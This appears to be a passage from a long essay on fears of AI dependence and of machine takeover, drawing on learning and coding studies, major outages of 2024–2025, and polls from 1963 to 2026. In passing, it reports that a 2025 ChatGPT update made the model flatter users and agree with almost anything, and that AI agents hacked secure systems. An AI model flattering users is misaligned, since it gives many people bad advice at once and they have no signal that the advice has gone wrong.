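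Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gain seemed to fade over the week for students who had AI write the essay, but only a handful did that, so the comparison is rough.

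*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, in an analysis of 2,383 students. Students with an AI tutor improved about 6 points more than those who watched unrelated videos, and by almost the same amount as those with a human tutor. The students took the test the same day, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

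These results conflict less than they seem to. Students practising mathematics learn mostly by doing the exercises, so a chatbot that supplies the answers removes most of the learning. Students learning about gene editing have to find and understand information, which a chatbot can explain. Most of the researchers also found that people who asked for explanations did better than people who asked for answers. This is limited evidence that asking for explanations helps, because participants usually chose how to use AI, and the keener ones may have chosen to ask for explanations.

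Programmers show the same pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. About half had an AI assistant. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the work, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked by hand. Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. This is awkward for a company that sells a programming assistant, because people need that skill to check the assistant's work.

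The study was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what the engineers would know after a month of using the library. Oertel and Klünder (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found a smaller difference. In their experiment, 35 people wrote programs both with and without AI, then looked for errors that the researchers had planted in them. In the code written without AI, they found 11 per cent more of the errors and worked 20 per cent faster. But they had produced the code much more quickly with AI, so an employer might reasonably accept the trade-off.

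### Who writes the code

By the autumn of 2026, it was common for engineers to write less code themselves and produce more with AI. In October, Infobae reported, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and spent more time directing and reviewing and less time writing code line by line.

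The 90 per cent figure measures who does the work, but it doesn't directly measure who still could. A head chef who rarely chops onions still knows how. Anthropic's engineers may also be better than ever at designing large systems, since they design so many. But the other figure raises a doubt about reviewing. If an engineer read everything they contributed in 2024, they cannot read 45 times as much now, so either AI does much of the checking as well as the writing, or much of the work goes unchecked.

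*Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions, describes people who report a fault with little more than "still not working" and leave the assistant to find the cause. They also ask the assistant what the program does and whether it is correct, which leaves its work without an independent check. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey, developers said that with AI they had less control over a program's design and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported no real change in how much they found and fixed bugs. These answers are self-reported, and the one about bugs is hard to reconcile with the sessions in *Programming by Chat*, unless developers counted telling an assistant to fix a bug as fixing it themselves.

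Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States also fell by more than 12 per cent in the autumn of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes. Kulveit and colleagues predicted something like this in 2025. They called it "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, making the takeover more likely.

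The fall in enrolment does not show that anyone has lost skills. Many students were probably responding to a shortage of entry-level jobs, and the field had grown so fast that some decline might have come anyway. Some people who would otherwise have enrolled may be teaching themselves to program with AI. Any shortage of experts would take years to appear, since most students who enrolled in 2026 will graduate around 2030. A more direct test of lost skills, of the kind Langdon Winner proposed, would be to disconnect the assistants for a while.

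### Three large outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers that used its software. The update required the software to read 21 pieces of information, but another part of the program supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had not caught the mismatch, partly because no earlier update had needed the 21st piece.

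CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already received it. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, but they included many in airlines, banks and hospitals. Many of them crashed every time they started, so they could not download the correction. Somebody had to go to each one, start it in a special mode and delete a file. As with the Mending Apparatus in Forster's story, the means of repair had failed too, but this time thousands of technicians could do the work without it. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again within six days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while some of its competitors were nearly back to normal after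 one or two, so the damage depended a good deal on how well each company could recover.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascading failure, like New York's in 1965. New York's began when lines disconnected because they were carrying too much power, whereas in Spain the voltage rose too high. Grid operators rely on certain power stations to hold the voltage down, and that day too few of them were doing so effectively. Some generators disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage up further, so more disconnected. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed within about half a minute, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. Some politicians blamed solar power, but investigators put more weight on how the operators and power stations had controlled the voltage, a problem that engineers know how to fix.

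Trains stopped between stations, and card payments and many mobile phones failed. Spain's main employers' association put the cost at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of the country's annual output. Newspapers linked several deaths to the blackout, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes. There was little disorder, and many people spent the evening outside around battery radios, much as New Yorkers had in 1965. Operators restarted the grid with power from France and Morocco and from hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity. Portugal's grid was working again soon after midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning.

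The third failure began late on 19 October 2025 in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, which run websites and apps for thousands of other companies. Amazon uses automatic programs to maintain the internet address of an important database. Two copies of one program interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other systems could not find the database, although it was still working. The programs could not restore the address, so engineers had to do it by hand, which took under three hours. By then, other systems had built up a backlog too large for them to clear, and Amazon acknowledged that it had no established procedure for restarting one of those systems. The whole recovery took about 15 hours.

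The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks, among other services. Owners of some internet-connected beds could not adjust the temperature. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million.

A smaller blackout showed a new way for one failure to cause another. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets, some of them at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a person at the company to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a queue built up. Waymo suspended its service until the next day. In 1971 Roberto Vacca had described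 the same weakness in telephone networks, where engineers assumed that only some subscribers would call at the same time.

### When many organisations use one model

AI services run by rival companies can fail together if they depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. Because this was a common-cause failure, someone who kept a subscription to one as a backup for the other could have lost access to both. Customers had little way of knowing in advance that the two services shared a supplier.

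A model can also fail while it keeps running, which may be worse than an outage because nothing alerts users that its advice has become bad. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days, because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. The change reached a huge number of people at once, whereas a human adviser who starts flattering people misleads only their own clients.

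Shared mistakes also matter when nothing has changed. Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same model in the same way, all five will reject the same one in ten. No employer would notice, because its error rate would be the same as before. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan called this situation "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting one crop, and showed that decisions can get worse overall even if the shared system is more accurate than each method it replaced.

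Using several models helps less than one might hope. A 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. This is not very surprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text, but it means that a second model is a less independent check than a second person. A programmer who has stopped reading the code and relies on one assistant to write it and another to approve it may have less protection than they think.

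None of the outages of 2024 and 2025 came close to the collapse that Vacca had predicted. His imaginary disaster began with a blackout from Illinois to Massachusetts. The Iberian blackout cut off two whole countries, but most people had electricity again before the food in their freezers had thawed. In each of these outages, the damage spread fast and then stopped, and repairs began from something that still worked. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a large failure will naturally grow until society breaks down.

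But the recoveries depended on very little equipment being physically damaged, on France and Morocco still having power to send to Spain, and on people who knew what to do without the usual tools. Amazon's engineers, for example, had to work out how to restart a system safely without written instructions. If AI takes over most of that work and fewer people learn it, the next such failure could take much longer to repair, even if it is no more likely.

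## What surveys and newspapers show about these fears, 1963 to 2026

Films are poor evidence of what the public fears, although they suggest that people used to fear machines like HAL and later came to fear ending up like the passengers in *WALL-E*. In 1962 Marcia Ascher suspected that ordinary people still dreaded rebellious computers, but her only evidence was one newspaper editorial. Researchers began to ask people directly soon afterwards, but they rarely asked the same question twice. A change in the answers means little if the wording, the country or the kind of people answering also changed.

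### A useful tool and an awesome machine

Robert Lee's survey of Americans appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970, but the interviews reportedly took place in 1963, before *Colossus* and *2001*. Lee found two main attitudes. One was that the computer is a beneficial tool, and the other was that it is an awesome machine that thinks for itself. The second tended to go with unease.

Lee found that the two attitudes were independent, meaning that how strongly a person held one barely predicted how strongly they held the other. Suppose half of adults see the computer as a useful tool and four in ten see it as a thinking machine. If the attitudes are independent, two in ten see it as both. These people can welcome what computers do for science and still find them uncanny, but a pollster who asks only whether computers are good or bad will miss this.

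Lee's second attitude is close to the fear of hostile machines but differs from it, because a machine might think without harming anyone. Neither attitude is about losing skills, so they don't show whether Americans in 1963 worried more about takeover or dependence.

### Canada in 1971

The Canadian government wanted to know how people would react to having a computer terminal at home, and it paid for a survey of 1,030 people in June 1971. Interviewers read out statements and asked whether people agreed. The Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) gives these results, among others:

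| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will make people think less | 55% | 38% |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43% | 38% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35% | 50% |
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28% | 60% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14% | 77% |

The belief that computers would make people think less was almost twice as common as the belief that computers would take over people's lives. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, which would seldom shift a figure by more than about 3 percentage points in a random sample of this size. If public fear followed the cinema, rebellious computers should have been the bigger worry, since the survey came three years after *2001: A Space Odyssey* and one year after the film of *Colossus*.

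Both fears had come up in discussion groups of about ten people that the researchers held in Toronto and Montreal in late 1970. Some people in Toronto thought they might lose the ability to learn, or even to remember, if they could get any information "at the touch of a button", as Forster's characters can. In Montreal the researchers noted a fear that the mind would atrophy from lack of exercise, and an "overall fear of man being taken over by 'robots'". Groups this small can show which fears exist, but not how common they are.

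The researchers also ran a factor analysis of the survey, which finds groups of questions that the same people tend to answer in the same way, as though a single attitude (a "factor") lay behind them. "Think less" and "take over our personal lives" fell into the same factor, which the researchers called "Depersonalization/Loss of Control". It also included unemployment, threats to family life and the feeling that individuals are just becoming numbers.

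Each answer has a *loading*, a measure of how closely it follows the factor. A loading of 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. "Think less" had a loading of 0.59 and "take over" 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that answer that the factor accounts for, here about 35 and 31 per cent. The product of the two loadings, about 0.33, is the correlation that the shared factor would produce between the two answers. So people who expected computers to take over were noticeably more likely than others to think that computers would weaken people's thinking, but plenty of people held only one of these views.

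The statement that computers can think the way humans can loaded only weakly (0.27) on a different factor, "Perceptions of Computer as Supermachine". Canadians who thought computers were very clever were therefore not especially likely to fear them.

If most people in 1971 did not sharply separate the two fears, it makes little sense to ask when one replaced the other among the public. However, the evidence that they did not is limited. The first factor may reflect only a general dislike of computers, which led people to agree with any complaint about them. The phrase "take over our personal lives" is also vague, since it could mean that computers will give orders or only that they will turn up everywhere. The seven factors together accounted for just 53 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the researchers wrote that attitudes to computers "do not form a sharply focused pattern".

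### Numbers, jobs and privacy

In the same year, *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, surveyed people in the United States. About 92 per cent agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers, and 54 per cent agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. But most Americans also thought computers were improving their lives, according to *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short article probably about the same survey.

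Four years later the magazine *Creative Computing* asked some similar questions. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) concluded that people had become more optimistic about most uses of computers. Among adults, 92 per cent still thought nobody could escape the computer's influence, but only 37 per cent now agreed that computers treated everyone as a number.

The fall of 17 points in four years is hard to interpret because different kinds of people answered the two surveys. The 843 people in the *Creative Computing* survey were not a representative sample. They lived in the United States and Germany, and about a third had training or experience in using computers, a far larger share than in the general population. In the Canadian survey, the most fearful people were mostly outside paid work, and the researchers thought they probably had the least contact with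 computers.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people without computer experience agree with a complaint about computers, and 20 per cent of people with experience do. If one person in twenty has experience, 58 per cent of the public will agree. If one in three has it, as in the magazine's survey, only about 47 per cent will, a fall of 11 points without anyone changing their mind.

The magazine's figures are also inconsistent. Ahl's article says that 36 per cent of respondents were young people or students, but the magazine's table of results counts 543 of the 843 as young, which is 64 per cent. Somebody seems to have swapped the two groups, so any comparison between young people and adults in this survey is unreliable.

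Later surveys were mostly about other worries. A Harris poll described in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* (1980) found that 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, while slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy. In the early 1980s Perry Morrison found that Australians worried about unemployment, dehumanisation and how much control computers might have over their lives. Morrison's results looked gloomier than Lee's, but this might equally be because attitudes had worsened over the years, because Australians differed from Americans, or because Morrison's questions prompted gloomier answers.

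Fears about jobs, privacy and being treated as a number are largely fears of what employers, banks and governments will do with computers. They are closer to the warning in *Dune* and do not fit well under either hostile machines or dependence.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Researchers can apply one method to every year of a newspaper archive, which they can't do with scattered polls. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three online workers to rate how optimistic each one was about AI and mark which hopes and concerns from a list it mentioned. For each year, they calculated the percentage of AI articles that mentioned each concern, so that a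 concern would not seem to grow just because the newspaper was writing more about AI.

Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the study's thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the last few years, and fear for jobs also rose sharply. The complaint that AI was making too little progress was most common in 1988 and then declined.

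The rise in fear of losing control is based on small numbers. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change an early year's figure a lot. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express the concern. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, about 45 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. Requiring two workers to agree would have removed the errors in the military test but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. Mistakes could make the trend less clear, but they could produce a false rise only if they became more common over the years.

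As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the marked paragraphs and ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015 on the discussion website Reddit. It found a similar rise, which is some evidence that the trend was not confined to one newspaper, though people who discuss AI on Reddit are not typical of the public. Newspaper articles are also an imperfect measure of public opinion, because readers may not share the fears a reporter describes, such as Elon Musk's, which the *New York Times* described in 2015.

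A more basic limitation for the history of the two fears is that the study's list of seven concerns included killer robots and cyborg soldiers, but not losing skills or relying too much on machines. Fast and Horvitz could therefore show that fear of losing control had grown in the newspaper, but could not compare that growth with any change in fear of dependence. The growth they found still counts against the view that hostile machines were mainly a worry of the 1960s.

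### Eight stories about AI

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, published a survey based on their four pairs of hopes and fears about AI. They described all eight to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked how concerned or excited each made them. People were more excited than concerned about only two of the eight, the hopes that AI will make life easier and that it will extend life. The other two hopes, that AI will fulfil people's desires and that it will give them power over others, caused more concern than excitement.

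People knew stories about automation best, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A quarter of those surveyed thought AI meant robots, so some may have been picturing something like the Terminator.

This method separates fears that a single question about AI in general would lump together. But the four pairs leave out lost skills and breakdowns, so the survey could not measure fears about either.

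### Weaker thinking and fewer friends

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about lost abilities directly in June 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults and asked whether the growing use of AI would make people better or worse at four things:

| Ability | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
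| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% |
| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% |

The rest expected no difference, weren't sure or didn't answer. In a separate question, 51 per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, while 21 per cent were as concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use it. Adults under 30 were more worried about lost ability than people aged 65 and over, by 57 to 46 per cent, so the worry is not just older people's distrust of a new machine. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) describes a later survey in which majorities also took a negative view of AI's effect on creative thinking and relationships.

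The near match between Pew's 53 per cent and the 55 per cent of Canadians who said in 1971 that computers would make people think less is probably a coincidence. Pew asked Americans about AI and creativity, while the Canadian survey asked about computers and thinking in general. Pew also let people say that AI would make no difference. The two figures therefore don't show that opinion stayed the same for 54 years. Neither survey tested whether machines weaken thinking, and experiments on that question in the 2020s gave mixed results.

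Pew also asked people to explain their views in their own words, which is useful because the pollster does not suggest the answers. Of the 57 per cent who rated the risks of AI as high, 27 per cent (about 15 per cent of all adults) mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, the most common answer. Another 17 per cent (about 10 per cent of all adults) mentioned problems in controlling AI. Not everyone in the second group feared a revolt. One man Pew quoted worried that society would be too slow to regulate AI. The 27 per cent figure may also be a little too high, if the survey's other questions about human abilities had already put the subject in people's minds.

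General worry about AI has risen. Pew has asked Americans the same question every year since 2021, when 37 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share was 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that another pollster found 68 per cent worried about the increased use of AI in 2023 and 73 per cent in 2026. Neither series shows which fear was behind the rise.

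### How many people fear extinction?

In September 2026 several current and former researchers at Anthropic warned in public that AI might kill everyone, and Dario Amodei called for slower development. Pollsters were soon asking Americans whether they agreed. Their headline figures look very different:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Of these, 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned.
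- In a poll for Politico, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes it, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one.
- In October an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll found that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

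The polls agree fairly well if one compares only the stronger answers, though the figures one could quote from them range from 17 to 73 per cent. In the first poll 38 per cent were very concerned, in the second 37 per cent saw at least a significant risk, and in the third 33 per cent saw a high one. So roughly a third of Americans took the danger very seriously that autumn, and about another third had milder worries.

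These figures cannot be compared with older ones from other countries. B&T's *57% Of Aussies Think AI Creates More Problems Than It Solves* reported that 20 per cent of Australians in 2023 said AI posed a risk of human extinction. That question covered only the next twenty years and allowed only yes or no answers, and the pollster ran the survey with a group that campaigns for AI safety. The American polls of 2026 followed weeks of alarming news, so some of the fear may fade.

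### Slow down, pause or stop

The results of polls about the pace of AI depended just as much on the answers people could choose from. The American figures below come from Quinnipiac, The Blaze's account of the Politico poll, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The British figures come from LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

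| Poll, autumn 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, US | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, US | Slow down | 47% |
| Politico, US | Pause development | 48% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, US | Slowing down would be a good thing | 55% |
| AP-NORC, US | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Opinium, UK | Pause the most powerful AI until there are stronger safeguards | 37% |
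| Opinium, UK | Stop development altogether | 18% |

The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing AI and letting it continue, so people who only wanted it to go more slowly had to pick one of these or say that they did not know. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, it was more popular than stopping. In the American polls, a majority, or close to one, wanted some restraint, but the polls do not show that half the country wanted a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most respondents wanted the United States to develop it faster than China, which would be difficult if the United States slowed down and China did not.

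Someone who wants AI to slow down may be worried about extinction, their job or a noisy data centre next door, so none of these answers shows which fear the person has.

### Both fears in one poll

The October poll for ABC News is more useful here because the same people answered questions about several dangers in the same format. Of those surveyed, 62 per cent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of extinction. The parties also differed less over dependence, which worried 68 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans, than over extinction, which worried 40 and 24 per cent.

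This does not prove that dependence was the greater fear. Extinction is about the worst outcome anyone could name, so people may fear it more even if they consider it less likely. More people might have seen a high risk if the question had described a milder threat from hostile machines. In the same poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which AI agents had done that summer. However, the question did not specify whether a person would be directing the AI.

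Many people who worried about AI seem to have been thinking of a person misusing it. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose human beings using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News found the two worries in the same order.

The Canadian survey of 1971 and the American poll of 2026 used different questions in different countries, so their percentages cannot be compared. But in both, the same people answered questions about both kinds of fear, and roughly twice as many expected machines to weaken people's minds as expected machines to take over or destroy humanity. This is evidence against the idea that the public first feared hostile machines and only later came to fear dependence. It is not conclusive, because the surveys were 55 years apart, and fear of hostile machines could have become the more common of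 the two for a time in between. Pollsters could get a better answer quite cheaply by putting the 1971 statements to a new sample of Canadians, first about computers and then about AI.
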